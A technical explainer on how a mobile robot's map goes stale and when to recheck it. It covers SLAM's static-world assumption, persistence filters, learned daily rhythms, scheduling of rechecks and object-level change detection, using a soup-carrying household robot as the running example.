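# When a robot should stop and check its map instead of acting on it

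## What makes a robot's map stale

A mobile robot's map records where the walls, free floor and objects are in a place, and when the robot last saw each of them. Indoor robots need a map because their sensors cover only what is in view, and the room they are heading for is usually behind a wall. But people leave boxes in corridors, shut doors and move chairs while the robot is charging, and the map stays the same. Sooner or later the robot's plan will depend on something it saw days ago, so it needs a rule for when to act on the map and when to check it first.

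Suppose a household robot has to carry a bowl of hot soup from the kitchen, down a hallway, to someone in the bedroom at the far end. It mapped the hallway a week ago and has not been there since. The floor was clear then except for a chair against the left wall, and the bedroom door was open. While carrying the soup, the robot can't brake hard, the tray hides part of the floor from its camera, and a bump that would be routine for a cleaning robot could scald someone.

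### What the map holds

The lowest layer of a robot's map is geometry, often stored as an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small cells and marks each one free, occupied or unexplored. *Lifelong update of semantic maps in dynamic environments* (Narayana, Kolling and colleagues, 2020) describes the maps used by iRobot's floor-cleaning robots in thousands of homes. These have a second map of walls, doors and named rooms on top of the grid, so an owner can send the robot to a room by name.

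A map can also go stale when objects move. In *Which Objects Stay?*, Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026) store each object's position and its uncertainty, a numerical summary of the object's appearance, a label in ordinary words, a running estimate of how likely the object is to stay put, and the time of the last informative observation. The soup robot's entry for the chair might read "chair, 3 m past the kitchen door, give or take 5 cm, last seen Tuesday at 10:15."

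Areas of the map marked "free" need a date too. If someone leaves a laundry basket in the middle of the hallway, the grid is wrong because it still marks that patch of floor as "free", but no object entry is wrong because the basket never had one.

The last item is the robot's own estimated position and heading. It describes the robot rather than the hallway, but the other items are useless without it. A location such as "3 m past the kitchen door" helps only if the robot can work out where the kitchen door is.

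### Why ordinary mapping assumes a world that stands still

Robots usually build a map and work out their own position in it at the same time, because each job depends on the other. This is called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) splits the work into a front-end and a back-end. The front-end turns camera images or laser scans into constraints, such as "this corner is the same corner as two seconds ago" or "the robot has moved 40 cm forward". The back-end finds the path and map that best fit all the constraints. Loop closures, where the robot recognises a place it visited earlier, are especially valuable because they let the back-end correct the small errors in measured motion that build up along the way.

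The still world is built into the equations. The textbook models each sensor reading as

z_t = h(x_t, m) + δ_t

where z_t is the reading at time t, x_t is the robot's position and heading at that time, m is the map, h is the function that predicts a reading from the two, and δ_t is noise. The m has no subscript t: there is one map for all times. So if the chair has moved, the software can treat the mismatch as noise, or shift its estimate of where the robot is, or settle on a compromise map that was never true on any day. It has no way to record that the chair moved.

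Assuming a static world limits the number of unknowns and lets a robot use readings from today and last week to locate the same wall. In *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016), Cadena, Carlone and colleagues judged this assumption sound for a single mapping run in a small space where nothing moves, but unsound over longer times and larger areas. Kessler, Gaudig and colleagues had already criticized classical SLAM in *What Is Different?* (2010) for keeping one snapshot and treating it as valid forever. Such software adds every new observation while it is mapping and none after it has finished.

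In a lived-in house, a robot can't rely for long on a map to which it adds everything it sees, or on one it never updates. For *Dynamic Pose Graph SLAM* (2012), Walcott-Bryant, Kaess and colleagues drove a robot repeatedly through a reading room and moved boxes by hand between passes. Standard SLAM, which adds everything, produced a cluttered map that still showed boxes in their old positions. A map that is never updated fails more slowly. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) describes such a map as gradually becoming irrelevant, and adds that any method of updating it must also keep out sensor noise.

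### Static, semi-static and moving things

*A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes into three tiers by how quickly they happen. People, pets and other robots move while the robot is watching. Walls and other parts of the building change over days to years, through renovation, and count as static for most purposes. Semi-static things fall in between. They stay the same during any one observation but may have moved, appeared, vanished or changed state by the next, typically after minutes to days. Examples include chairs, boxes, and doors that may be open or shut.

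These labels describe when an object moves relative to the robot's visits, not what kind of object it is. A chair is moving while someone drags it and semi-static after they let go. The terms also vary between papers. Giberna and colleagues found the same relocated chair described as a semi-static change, a movable object and a node with a persistence attribute.

Semi-static objects, which stay still but are occasionally moved, are the natural source of stale map entries. A robot can track a person walking down the hallway because the person moves from one camera frame to the next. But if someone leaves a laundry basket there while the robot is in the kitchen, the basket is already motionless when the camera reaches it. Qian, Chatrath and colleagues (2022) point out in *POCD* that commonly used detectors look for motion, so they tend to miss changes that happened while the robot was offline.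 Finding those changes requires a different technique that compares the old record with the current reading.

### What "stale" means

A map entry is stale if it was right when the robot recorded it and is no longer right because the world has changed.

An entry's age affects only how likely it is to be stale and is not part of this definition. That likelihood grows much faster for some objects than for others, so a ten-minute-old entry for the bedroom door may already be stale while the week-old entry for the hallway wall is almost certainly fine.

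The words "because the world has changed" are needed because SLAM software can also make a correct entry wrong by revising its own map. Narayana and colleagues note that even the grid cells for fixed objects can shift slightly from one run to the next, as the software improves its estimate of where the robot was. An entry can therefore shift off a wall that never moved, which is a bookkeeping error.

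Whether a map entry is stale also depends on the current state of the hallway, which the robot can only estimate. It may therefore keep an object on the map after it has gone, or delete one that is still there. Canh and colleagues score their system on both errors and call the second premature pruning. A robot that deleted every doubtful entry would have no stale ones, but little of its map would remain.

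### Four conditions that look like staleness

Several faults can produce the same mismatch between a robot's map and its latest reading. It helps to tell them apart because they need different repairs.

A robot may find an object missing from its map because it never mapped that area. Suppose an open cupboard door hid one corner of the hallway when the robot mapped it a week ago. If the robot now finds an umbrella stand there, the stand may have been there for years. Walcott-Bryant and colleagues separate such newly seen objects from actual changes when they compare an old grid with a new one. Under their rules, something arrived if a cell went from free to occupied, and something left if it went from occupied to free. A cell that went from unknown to occupied is labeled "static" because there is no recorded change.

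An entry can also be wrong from the start. Canh and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label objects in simulated homes. Its labels matched the exact object type for only about a third of the tracked objects. Some of the errors were presumably near misses, but errors this frequent still matter. If the map lists a footstool as a box and the robot later identifies it correctly, the new label is not evidence that someone replaced a box with a footstool.

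Sometimes the map is right but the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong. The extreme case is what the textbook calls the kidnapped robot: someone carries the robot somewhere else, and its software has no record of the move. Small errors are more common and harder to spot. If the soup robot's heading is off by 5 degrees, a chair 4 m ahead appears about 35 cm to one side of its mapped place. Everything else will be off too, whereas the walls would still line up if only the chair had moved. The two faults can make each other worse. A robot that works out its position from furniture will get it wrong when the furniture moves, and Kessler and colleagues warn that the whole SLAM solution can then fail.

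Finally, the sensor may fail to detect an object that is there. A glass-topped table may return almost nothing to a laser scanner, and steam from the bowl can blur a camera. Canh and colleagues allow for this with two rules. A missing object counts as a "miss" only if its location was in view; otherwise the robot records no evidence either way. Even a miss counts as weak evidence, because the filter includes a probability of overlooking an object that is present. In one of their illustrations that probability is 0.2, so one look in five would fail to find a mug that had not moved. A sensor failure can also hide a real change, so the robot sees no mismatch with its map.

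In real homes, these causes occur together. Narayana and colleagues tested their software on 425 cleaning runs by 25 robots. Their basic method failed to carry the room layout over from one run's map to the next in 20.92 per cent of runs. Adding corrections for small discrepancies reduced this to 1.41 per cent. In one example, walls that were continuous on the old map were broken on the new one. The researchers attribute this to moved objects or sensing errors, but comparing the two maps did not show which.

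### Three hard cases

Whether a map is stale depends on what the robot recorded. If a bedroom door that is usually open is shut today, a record that the door is open is stale, but records that there is a doorway and that the door is usually open are still right. A robot that keeps only a single grid can't distinguish these records. Narayana and colleagues show a case in which a robot sensed obstacles where a doorway had been and treated the room as closed off. Kessler and colleagues reasoned that a single observation can't show whether a state is the usual one or an exception, so they gave each spot several layers of memory that decay at different speeds. The short-term layer can then record the shut door while the long-term layer still records it as open.

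**Someone has nudged the chair by 10 cm.** Under this definition, whether the map entry is stale depends on the tolerance chosen. The entry is still right if it only has to be good to 15 cm, but stale if the robot needs to grasp the back of the chair. The robot may also be unable to detect the move. Canh and colleagues count a recognised object as relocated when its squared displacement, scaled by the combined uncertainty of the stored position, the robot's position and the new measurement, passes a statistical cut-off of about 11.3. For a 10 cm move in one direction, that requires a combined standard deviation below roughly 3 cm. At 5 cm the score is (10/5)² = 4, so the software treats the chair as unmoved and blends the new position into the old. Such small moves are close to the accuracy limit of ordinary maps. Cadena and colleagues had an accuracy of 10 cm in mind when they called flat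 indoor mapping with a laser scanner largely solved.

Someone took a mug from the hallway shelf on Wednesday, drank from it and put it back. The map's entry for the mug was stale for an hour but is correct again, so the robot loses nothing by relying on it. The robot does miss some information about how the mug moves. The filter in *Which Objects Stay?* estimates how likely an object is to stay put from whether it is in place at successive visits, so it counts a mug that left and came back between visits as one that stayed. If an object's movements follow a pattern, the map can store the pattern. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) does this for objects that move among a fixed set of places, using three weeks of observations in a laboratory. An entry such as "on the desk by day, on the shelf at night" can stay correct even if the object moves often.

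### Stale entries that matter

Most stale entries in a robot's map of a house are harmless at any given moment. If someone has turned the living-room sofa around, the map is wrong about the sofa, but a robot carrying soup down the hallway can still follow its planned route. A stale entry matters to a task when correcting it would change what the robot should do next.

How much harm a stale map does depends largely on where it is wrong. Qian, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*, argue that outdated knowledge does disproportionate harm along the planned path, in narrow passages and at blind corners. The robot may collide with something, get stuck, replan unnecessarily or drive too cautiously. Missing an obstacle is also worse than mapping one that is no longer there. The soup robot can spill soup if there is a basket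 on floor marked "free", but if a chair has left its mapped place, the robot at most swerves unnecessarily.

That changes if the errand is to fetch the chair. *Learning to Evolve* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on this kind of task by moving, removing or adding objects after the robot had made its map. Moved targets ended up more than 1.5 m away. Arriving at the old coordinates counted as a failure, and correctly reporting that the target had gone counted as a success. Less obviously, the robot may use a wardrobe well clear of its path as the landmark to work out its own position, and if someone shifts the wardrobe, every other entry in the map becomes harder to use.

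So a robot can't tell from a map entry alone whether the entry needs checking. In 2016, Cadena and colleagues listed when map information becomes outdated and can be discarded as an open problem. They wrote that this clearly depends on the task, and they knew of no grounded answer.

### Carry on, look again, ask or stop

When a map entry is in doubt, the robot can carry on, look again, ask a person or stop. Carrying on without seeking new information risks spilling the soup on someone if the entry is stale and the error matters. Looking again at the particular place before relying on the entry takes time, during which the soup cools, and the robot may still miss what is there. A person it asks may be asleep, busy or mistaken. iRobot's software asks the owner about some conflicts between old and new maps, and the owner can supply the missing information or reject the update. Stopping leaves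 the soup undelivered and may be unsafe, since someone coming round the corner could walk into a robot holding a bowl of hot liquid.

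## How quickly a map ages and when to check it again

A robot that has not been down the hallway for a week still knows how old each entry on its map is. To turn that age into a probability, it needs a change rate: how often, on average, people move or alter the object, written λ. If moves come at random at that rate and nobody puts the object back, an entry recorded a time t ago is stale with probability

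1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose people move the hallway chair every 10 days on average. Then λ is 0.1 per day, and after 7 days the chair's entry is stale with probability 1 − e^(−0.7), which is 0.50. For a sofa that people move once every two years, λ is 1/730 per day and the probability after a week is 0.01. The sofa's entry would take about 17 months to become as likely to be stale as the chair's is after a week.

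Assuming that objects move at random is a strong assumption. It means that a chair is as likely to move at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., and that a year without moving makes it no less likely to move tomorrow. It also means that each object moves independently of the others, which is wrong when someone moves several of them to vacuum.

The condition that nobody puts the object back matters most for the floor. People leave a laundry basket in the hallway and later take it away, so the floor keeps returning to the state on the map. Lehnert and Precup, in *Building a Curious Robot for Mapping* (2014), therefore counted two kinds of change for each map cell, from free to blocked and from blocked to free. If these happen at rates a and b, a patch last seen free is now blocked with probability

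a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

Suppose the hallway stays clear for 10 days on average before someone leaves a basket there, and the basket stays for half a day. The probability that the floor is blocked is 0.04 one day after the robot saw it clear, 0.05 after a week, and still 0.05 after a year. After about two days, the age of the "free" entry no longer helps predict whether the hallway is blocked. The chance stays at about one in twenty, which may be too high for a robot carrying soup.

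### Combining age with sightings

The robot also sees, or fails to see, objects as it passes them. *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) combines these observations with ageing in a persistence filter, which tracks the probability p that each object is still where the map has it.

When the robot first detects the chair, p is 1. While the robot is away, p shrinks by a factor of e^(−λt), so after a week it is 0.50. When the robot next looks at the spot, the filter adjusts p using two error rates of the object detector: P_M, the chance of overlooking an object that is there, and P_F, the chance of reporting one that has gone. If the detector reports the chair, p becomes

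p(1 − P_M) / [p(1 − P_M) + (1 − p)P_F]

and if it reports nothing, p becomes

pP_M / [pP_M + (1 − p)(1 − P_F)]

With both error rates at 0.1, one sighting raises the chair's probability from 0.50 to 0.90, and one miss lowers it to 0.10. Ageing then starts again from the new value, so three days after the sighting the probability has fallen to 0.67. A second miss straight after the first lowers it to about 0.01 if the two looks fail independently. If steam from the bowl blurred the camera both times, the second miss adds little evidence and 0.01 is far too low.

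The filter's rate, λ, can also vary over time. In an office that closes overnight, for example, it can drop to zero until morning. When an object's rate is unknown, Rosen and colleagues average over all rates corresponding to stays of seconds to decades. An object that the robot keeps finding in place over many visits probably has a low rate, so the probability that it is still there falls more slowly between looks. With a single fixed λ, that probability would fall just as fast after a hundred sightings as after one.

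Rosen and colleagues compared the filter with a rule that takes the detector's latest report as true, using simulated sightings of an object that vanished at a random moment. Even when it wasn't given the true rate, the filter was closer to the truth in most settings. The simple rule did better when the detector seldom erred and the robot seldom returned, because the filter's estimated probability that an object was still there fell even when the object hadn't gone. The filter was clearly better for deciding when to delete the object from the map, since fewer of its deletions were wrong and it missed fewer objects that had gone.

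### Learning daily and weekly rhythms

A bedroom door that is open by day and shut at night needs more than a change rate. Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues, in *Spectral Analysis for Long-Term Robotic Mapping* (2014), proposed learning the rhythm itself. The robot records the door's state over time as a string of ones and zeros. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular waves of different lengths, then finds the cycles in that record. The robot keeps the few strongest waves and adds them up to get the probability that the door is open at any future time. Krajník, Fentanes and colleagues, in *FreMEn*, write this as

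p(t) = p₀ + Σ pⱼ cos(ωⱼt + φⱼ)

where p₀ is the share of the time that the door is open, and each cosine is one cycle with its own strength pⱼ, frequency ωⱼ and timing φⱼ. The software cuts off any result below 0 or above 1.

In the 2014 study, the researchers aimed a robot's sensors at an office door for a week and collected 18 million readings. Fifteen waves were enough to reproduce 95 per cent of that week's readings, but two or three worked best for predicting two days of the following week. The extra waves had presumably captured one-off events, such as a long meeting on the Thursday.

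A rhythm alone ignores what the robot saw five minutes ago. Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues, in *Persistent Localization and Life-long Mapping in Changing Environments* (2016), added this by blending the last observation with the rhythm:

p(t) = s·e^(−Δt/T) + f(t)·(1 − e^(−Δt/T))

Here s is the last observed state (1 for open, 0 for shut), Δt is the time since then, T is the average time between changes, and f(t) is the rhythm's prediction. Suppose the bedroom door changes every 4 hours on average, the robot last saw it open, and the rhythm gives a 0.3 chance that it is open now. The blended probability that the door is open is 0.85 if the robot saw it an hour ago and 0.33 if it saw it 12 hours ago. After a week the old sighting has almost no weight, so the soup robot should rely on the rhythm's prediction for that time of day.

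Krajník and colleagues used these maps on a robot that patrolled an open-plan office with about 20 researchers, where cupboard doors often stood open by day. They counted how often normal navigation failed and the robot needed a special manoeuvre to recover. This happened 3 times in 20 weekend patrols, when little changed in the office. On weekday afternoons, it happened 21 times in 20 patrols with a map that adapted only slowly, and 13 times in 20 patrols with a map predicted for the time of day. The predicted map helped, but the robot still failed about four times as often as at the weekend. The samples are small, though, and the patrols took place at different times.

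This robot searched only for cycles lasting between an hour and a day, so its maps could not represent differences between a Saturday and a Tuesday. To learn a weekly rhythm, a robot needs several weeks of observations spread throughout the week. A household robot that enters the hallway only at breakfast can't learn what happens there in the evening. The standard Fourier transform also needs readings at regular intervals, which working robots rarely get, so *FreMEn* recommends a version that handles irregular readings.

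In *Persistent Localization*, a single faulty map corrupted the learned model at the 36th of 70 replayed patrols. Rejecting new maps that differed too much from the prediction prevented this, but the same rule could reject a correct map of a rearranged room.

Another weakness of the persistence filter is that it treats an object that has vanished as gone for good. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) pairs it with a matching filter for reappearance. When the probability that an object is present falls below 0.05, *Perpetua* switches to estimating when the object will come back, and it switches back when the probability passes 0.95. Each filter can also represent several typical durations, such as a short absence and a long one.

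The methods predicted which spaces would be occupied in two camera views of a car park. In one view, Perpetua was the most accurate however far ahead it predicted. In the other, frequency maps were more accurate than Perpetua for predictions more than about 10 hours ahead. This makes sense because a recent sighting loses its value within hours, while a daily pattern remains useful. It suggests that for a week-old map of a hallway, knowing the household's habits may help more than a better filter.

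### How often to check each entry

A robot can use ageing formulas to identify doubtful map entries, but it can't check all of them all the time. *Memory for Attention* (Ghosh, 2026) treats checking as a limited resource to divide among the entries.

Suppose the robot checks an entry at regular intervals of length d. The entry is right just after each check, and its probability of being stale then climbs until the next one. Averaged over the interval, that probability is

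1 − (1 − e^(−λd))/(λd)

For the chair that people move every 10 days, the average staleness is 0.28 with weekly checks and 0.05 with daily checks. When λd is small, the formula is close to λd/2, so halving the time between checks roughly halves the average staleness.

Now give each entry i an importance wᵢ, which says how much it matters if that entry is stale, and let the robot check it fᵢ times per day. The interval is then 1/fᵢ, and the total cost of staleness over the whole map is approximately

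Σ wᵢλᵢ/(2fᵢ)

The robot has to make this as small as possible while the fᵢ add up to a fixed budget K. Slightly more checking of entry i lowers the cost at a rate of wᵢλᵢ/(2fᵢ²). If that saving were larger for the chair than for the sofa, the robot could do better by moving some checks from the sofa to the chair. In the best schedule the saving is therefore equal for every entry, which happens when

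fᵢ is proportional to √(wᵢλᵢ)

So an object that changes four times as often should get only twice as many checks, and so should one that matters four times as much. Suppose the robot can make three checks a week, divided between the chair and an equally important footstool that people move every 40 days. The rule gives two checks to the chair and one to the footstool, and their average staleness adds up to about 0.26. Dividing the checks equally would give 0.29, and so would dividing them four to one, in proportion to the change rates, because that would reduce the chair's staleness but increase the footstool's.

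The square-root rule relies on the approximation λd/2, which fails for entries that change about as often as the robot checks them. Ghosh's own experiments are in that range. In them, the exact solution lowered staleness by about another 3 per cent and gave no checks to about 13 per cent of the entries. These were unimportant objects that changed so fast that the result of a check was soon out of date.

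A better policy scores each entry afresh at every step and checks the K entries with the highest scores. Ghosh takes the score from the theory of restless bandits, which deals with choosing among options that keep changing while nobody attends to them. For an entry last checked n steps ago, with a probability λ of changing at each step, this score, called the Whittle index, is

w × [(1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ)/λ − n(1 − λ)ⁿ]

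Suppose each step is one day, and a mug is as important as the chair (λ = 0.1) but has an even chance of moving each day (λ = 0.5). Two days after the last check, the mug scores 1.0 and the chair 0.28, so the robot should check the mug. After two weeks, the chair scores 4.5 and the mug 2.0, so it should check the chair. Both entries are probably wrong by then, but a corrected entry for the chair will stay right for longer. With the true change rates, this policy gave 4.1 per cent less staleness than the square-root rule.

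### Is it worth remembering what changed?

Both policies need a change rate for every object. The robot can guess the rate from the object's category, since mugs move more often than wardrobes, or estimate it from what it found at earlier checks. Ghosh compared the two on 951 movable objects from 40 scenes in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. The robot could check 6 per cent of the objects at each step, and the software moved each object at random according to its rate.

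The memory-based estimate starts at the category guess and shifts toward the object's own record as checks accumulate. With the square-root rule, it produced 1.7 to 6.5 per cent less staleness than the category guess. The gain was largest when an object's rate of movement was unrelated to its category. It was 1.7 per cent when every object moved exactly as its category predicted, so there was nothing to learn. Ghosh attributes that gain to a flaw in the square-root schedule. With the Whittle index, the memory-based estimate produced 1.2 per cent more staleness than the category guess in those same runs, and 4.5 per cent less when rate and category were unrelated.

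These gains are small, and they depend on how much individual objects differ from their category. Ghosh set that variation by hand, and nobody has measured it in real homes. The gains also depend on how good the category guess is. When Ghosh replaced the category figures with guesses that the image-and-text model CLIP made from pictures, the advantage of using memory rose to 21–26 per cent. It fell to 7–13 per cent once Ghosh rescaled CLIP's guesses to the right average and spread.

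A much simpler policy that uses no change rates did nearly as well. It multiplies each entry's age by its importance and checks the entries with the highest results first. Memory outperformed it by only 0.1 to 3.8 per cent when a few objects mattered much more than the rest. When all objects mattered equally, the simple policy did better, except where change rates were unrelated to category.

Ghosh also simulated a fetching job in 25 scenes, in which a stale entry sends the robot to the wrong place. When rates were unrelated to category, memory gave 4.9 per cent fewer wasted trips than the category guess but did no better than checking the oldest entries first. When category half determined the rates, memory did as well as the category guess, but checking the oldest entries first was about 4 per cent better than either. Weighting age by importance therefore seems a sensible default for a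 household robot without a long record.

### Learning a rate from rare looks

One objection to all these methods is that a robot seldom has enough observations to estimate λ well. Suppose it checks the sofa once a week for eight weeks and finds it in place every time. A sofa that people moved every 19 days on average would still be in place at all eight checks one time in twenty. So these checks can't reliably distinguish a sofa that moves every month from one that moves every ten years.

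When an object moves several times between looks, the robot sees at most one change. If it looks at a mug once a week and finds it moved every time, a simple count gives one move a week, even if people move it daily. Ghosh's estimate has this bias, which makes frequently and rarely moved objects look more alike than they are. Canh and colleagues avoid it by treating each such finding as "at least one move since the last look".

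Checking by change rate can also limit what the robot learns. In Lehnert and Precup's simulations, a robot that chose where to go only by estimated change rate found a few busy cells and kept returning to them, so it mapped the rest poorly. When it instead went to the places it had not seen for the longest time, it built a complete map. The best robot learned when to use each strategy, and it learned the change rates faster than robots that used only one.

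Canh and colleagues tested a handwritten table of how long objects typically stay in one place. It gave chairs 5 to 14 days and sofas one to five years, much like the figures used for the soup robot here. The table's predictions were worse than those from a single average rate for all objects, both in simulation and on repeated scans of real rooms. In simulation, the table ranked objects well by how likely they were to move when it had the correct labels, but its durations were inaccurate. However, the simulator did not set change rates by object type, which put the table at a disadvantage.

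For each new object, Canh and colleagues found the 30 objects in their training data most similar in appearance and size, and estimated its rate of change from how those had behaved. This gave the best predictions of the methods they compared, both in simulation and on scans of 47 real environments. Adjusting the rate to the individual object's own history helped slightly in simulation but made no difference on the real scans, most of which had too few repeat visits. On a set of five rooms where people rearranged things between almost every visit, a single tuned rate did better. The real scans lacked reliable dates, so the researchers treated them as one day apart. The results therefore show that the method can rank real objects by how quickly they change, but not how many days an object such as a chair stays in place.

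A single picture may be enough to estimate how soon an object will move. In *PreSIST*, Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026) asked a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, to describe the scene and the object. From these descriptions, a language model estimated the times by which a quarter and three quarters of such objects would have moved. It estimated under half a second for a cutting board that someone was washing, and 10 minutes to 2 hours for one resting on the counter. A table of rates by category gave the same estimate for both.

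On kitchen videos, the probabilities from this method were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.41 for the category table. The method was weakest on footage covering a single day. It takes 7 to 9 seconds per object, but a smaller model trained on its answers takes about 0.04 seconds and is nearly as accurate. The persistence filter can use such an estimate as its starting rate, which the robot's own sightings then correct.

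### The cost of getting there

Ghosh's schedule counts every check as one unit, wherever the object is. A real robot may only have to turn its camera to check the hallway chair, but travel to the garage to check a box. One look down the hallway can also cover the chair, the bedroom door and the floor between them. Ghosh leaves both travel and shared views to other parts of the robot's software. In a house, a robot would probably have to schedule viewpoints instead of objects, adding up the scores of everything visible from each spot and weighing the total against the travel time. Santos, Krajník and Duckett also plan by place, using maps that change with time to choose where a robot can expect to learn most.

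Travel also affects whether a check succeeds. Ghosh measured how often a detector found objects in rendered views of eight scenes, and the average from random viewpoints was only 15 per cent. At that success rate, scheduling by memory did 2.8 per cent worse than the category guess, because most of the recorded looks had failed. The two methods did equally well at a success rate of about 30 per cent, and scheduling by memory did about 2 per cent better at higher rates. So a robot that saves time by checking from wherever it happens to be may learn less about its map than one that makes fewer checks from better positions.

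## Detecting that a place has changed

A robot can estimate how likely a map entry is to be stale from the entry's age and past sightings. Once the place is in view, the robot can compare the entry with its current sensor readings. For the hallway chair, it uses the map and its own position to predict what the camera should show, then looks for a difference too large to be noise. It can compare individual cells, surfaces or whole objects.

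### Cells, surfaces and objects

In the simplest method, the robot lays a new occupancy grid over the old one and counts the contradictory cells, which are free in one and occupied in the other. Walls are thin on a grid, so an alignment error of a single cell can produce contradictory cells along the whole length of a wall that hasn't moved. Holoch, Kurz and Biber (2022), in *Detecting Invalid Map Merges in Lifelong SLAM*, used cells 2.5 cm wide and expanded each occupied area by three cells on every side before comparing. This reduces the effect of small misalignments but also makes small changes harder to detect.

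Surface comparison can use a truncated signed distance function (TSDF), which divides space into small cubes and stores the distance from each cube to the nearest surface. The distance is positive in front of the surface and negative behind it, and the TSDF caps it at a set limit. Unlike counting contradictory cells, comparing an old TSDF with a new one gives an estimate of how far a surface has shifted.

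Cell and surface comparisons both go wrong when the robot sees only part of something. Suppose someone has moved a long bookcase, and the robot can see only the place where its left end used to be. Either comparison deletes the left end from the map and leaves the right end. If the map records the bookcase as one object, the robot can remove all of it.

In 2022, Qian and colleagues tested their mapping system, POCD, in a warehouse where people moved walls of cardboard boxes between the robot's passes. On one route, software that assumes a static world produced a map in which 60.6 per cent of the occupied cubes were right. Correcting the map cube by cube raised this to 76.3 per cent, and POCD, which tracks whole objects, reached 80.2 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the map at all, and tracking objects added about four points.

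Objects have also become the usual unit of comparison because people move objects and ask for them by name. Comparing map cells can show that something in the hallway has changed, but a robot sent to fetch the chair has to determine whether the chair moved.

### A consistency score for each object

Many later systems build on POCD's method, which scores how likely each object is to be where the map shows it. The software groups the camera's depth readings into clusters and matches each cluster to a nearby mapped object of similar shape and category. If a mapped object should be in view but matches no cluster, the software treats it as missing.

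For each matched object, the software builds one TSDF from the mapped points and another from the new ones, and averages the difference between them:

Δ = ± (c/|Ω|) × Σ |new distance − mapped distance|

Here Ω is the set of cubes that both TSDFs cover, c is a scaling factor, and the sign shows whether the object has moved towards the camera or away from it. Δ is close to zero for a chair that hasn't moved and is set to a large fixed value, Δ_max, for one that is missing.

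The software then weighs two explanations for Δ. If the chair has not moved, Δ is only noise, and small values are much likelier than large ones. If the chair has moved, it could be anywhere, so every value up to Δ_max is equally likely. Combining the two gives

p(Δ) = v × N(Δ; l, τ²) + (1 − v) × U(−Δ_max, Δ_max)

where v is the consistency score, N is a bell curve of width τ centred on l, U is a flat distribution, and l is a running estimate of the change, which starts at zero.

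Suppose the chair's score is 0.8, τ is 5 cm and Δ_max is 1 m. A difference of 2 cm is then 98 per cent likely to be noise, and one of 10 cm is still 90 per cent likely to be. The two explanations are equally likely at about 14 cm, and at 20 cm the probability of noise is only 2 per cent.

The consistency score is uncertain, so POCD stores it as a Beta distribution with two counts, α for readings that agree with the map and β for readings that disagree. The expected score is α/(α + β). Each new reading adds one to the total, split between α and β according to how likely it is that the reading agrees or disagrees with the map. The exact result is a mixture of two distributions, which the software replaces with the closest single distribution. The object's category also affects the score, raising it for a shelf and lowering it for another robot.

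Ignoring the object's category, suppose the chair starts with α = 8 and β = 2, for a score of 0.80. One reading that is off by 20 cm lowers the score to 0.73, and seven such readings in a row lower it to about 0.47. If the removal threshold is 0.5, the software then erases the chair and all its cubes, and adds the chair at its new position as a new object.

A single bad camera frame therefore can't delete anything. But a score can also become too hard to change. After 1,000 sightings of the chair in place, it would take about 1,000 contrary readings to overturn the score. POCD prevents this by skipping any update that would raise the score above an upper limit.

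The removal threshold is set by hand. Raising it produces more false alarms but fewer missed changes. Each camera frame also counts as separate evidence. POCD processed about 4.6 frames per second on the warehouse route, so seven contrary readings take about a second and a half, and a puff of steam from the soup could last longer than that.

*Perceptive Hierarchical-Task MPC for Sequential Mobile Manipulation in Unstructured Semi-Static Environments* (2026) uses POCD's object model inside the planner of a wheeled robot with an arm.

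### Telling similar objects apart

POCD recognises 16 categories of warehouse object, too few for a house. *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) keeps the consistency score but replaces the fixed list with general image models that can outline and describe almost any object. A language model decides whether each type of object usually stays put. While an object is out of view, its score decays, faster for a chair than for a coffee table, so a single score reflects both what the robot saw and how long ago it saw it.

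The software moves an object whose score falls too low onto a list of missing objects, in case it turns up again. In one demonstration, the researchers took away a tennis ball, rolled in a football and then put the tennis ball back. The software treated the two balls as different objects and recognised the tennis ball when it returned.

The robot also used the scores to decide where to drive. In two offices joined by a hallway, it had ten minutes to find what the researchers had changed. Using the scores, it found 87.5 per cent of the added objects and all of the removed ones. When it drove to random places instead, it found 37.5 per cent of the added objects and 40 per cent of the removed ones. On a fixed patrol, it found 25 per cent of the added objects and none of the removed ones. In a single office, all three methods did about equally well, which suggests that the scores help most when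 the robot wouldn't otherwise see everything. Averaged over both settings, the robot found 95 per cent of changes with the scores and 67 per cent when driving at random. The tests were small, with 25 mapped objects in one setting and 34 in the other.

A single numerical summary per object is not enough to detect a replacement when the old and new objects look alike. Oh, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS-Map*, tested Bogenberger's system on a car park where one car had often taken another's space. Its F1 score for detecting the replaced cars was 0.446, while OASIS-Map scored 0.783. F1 combines the share of reported changes that are real with the share of real changes that are reported, and a perfect score is 1.

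To tell whether a car is the same one seen before, the software matches small patches of the two images instead of whole objects. If most patches find a strong match, it is the same car. If most find only a weak match, it is probably a similar car. If a few match strongly and the rest not at all, something may be hiding part of the car, and the software waits for more views. It also labels an unmatched object "unknown" until more than half of the object's volume has been in view on both visits, so seeing only one chair leg can't lead it to report the chair missing.

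The indoor results matter more for a household robot, and they are weaker. In a room from 3RScan, a public collection of repeated room scans, OASIS-Map correctly linked 6 of 12 moved objects to their old entries and made no wrong links, for an F1 of 0.667. But when scored on every point in the 3D scan, it labelled less than a quarter of the moved points as moved, and its F1 was 0.353. For things that had appeared or disappeared, measuring distances between the old and new points did better, at 0.314 against 0.241. The researchers left opening doors out of the evaluation, so the results don't cover the soup robot's bedroom door.

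*FOCUS* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) handles look-alikes more fully by giving each object three possible states: persisted, replaced or removed. Depth readings can show that a box has gone, because the camera now sees the wall behind it, but not that someone has swapped it for another box of the same size. FOCUS therefore stores a colour model of the scene, renders what the camera should see from its current position, and compares that with the real image.

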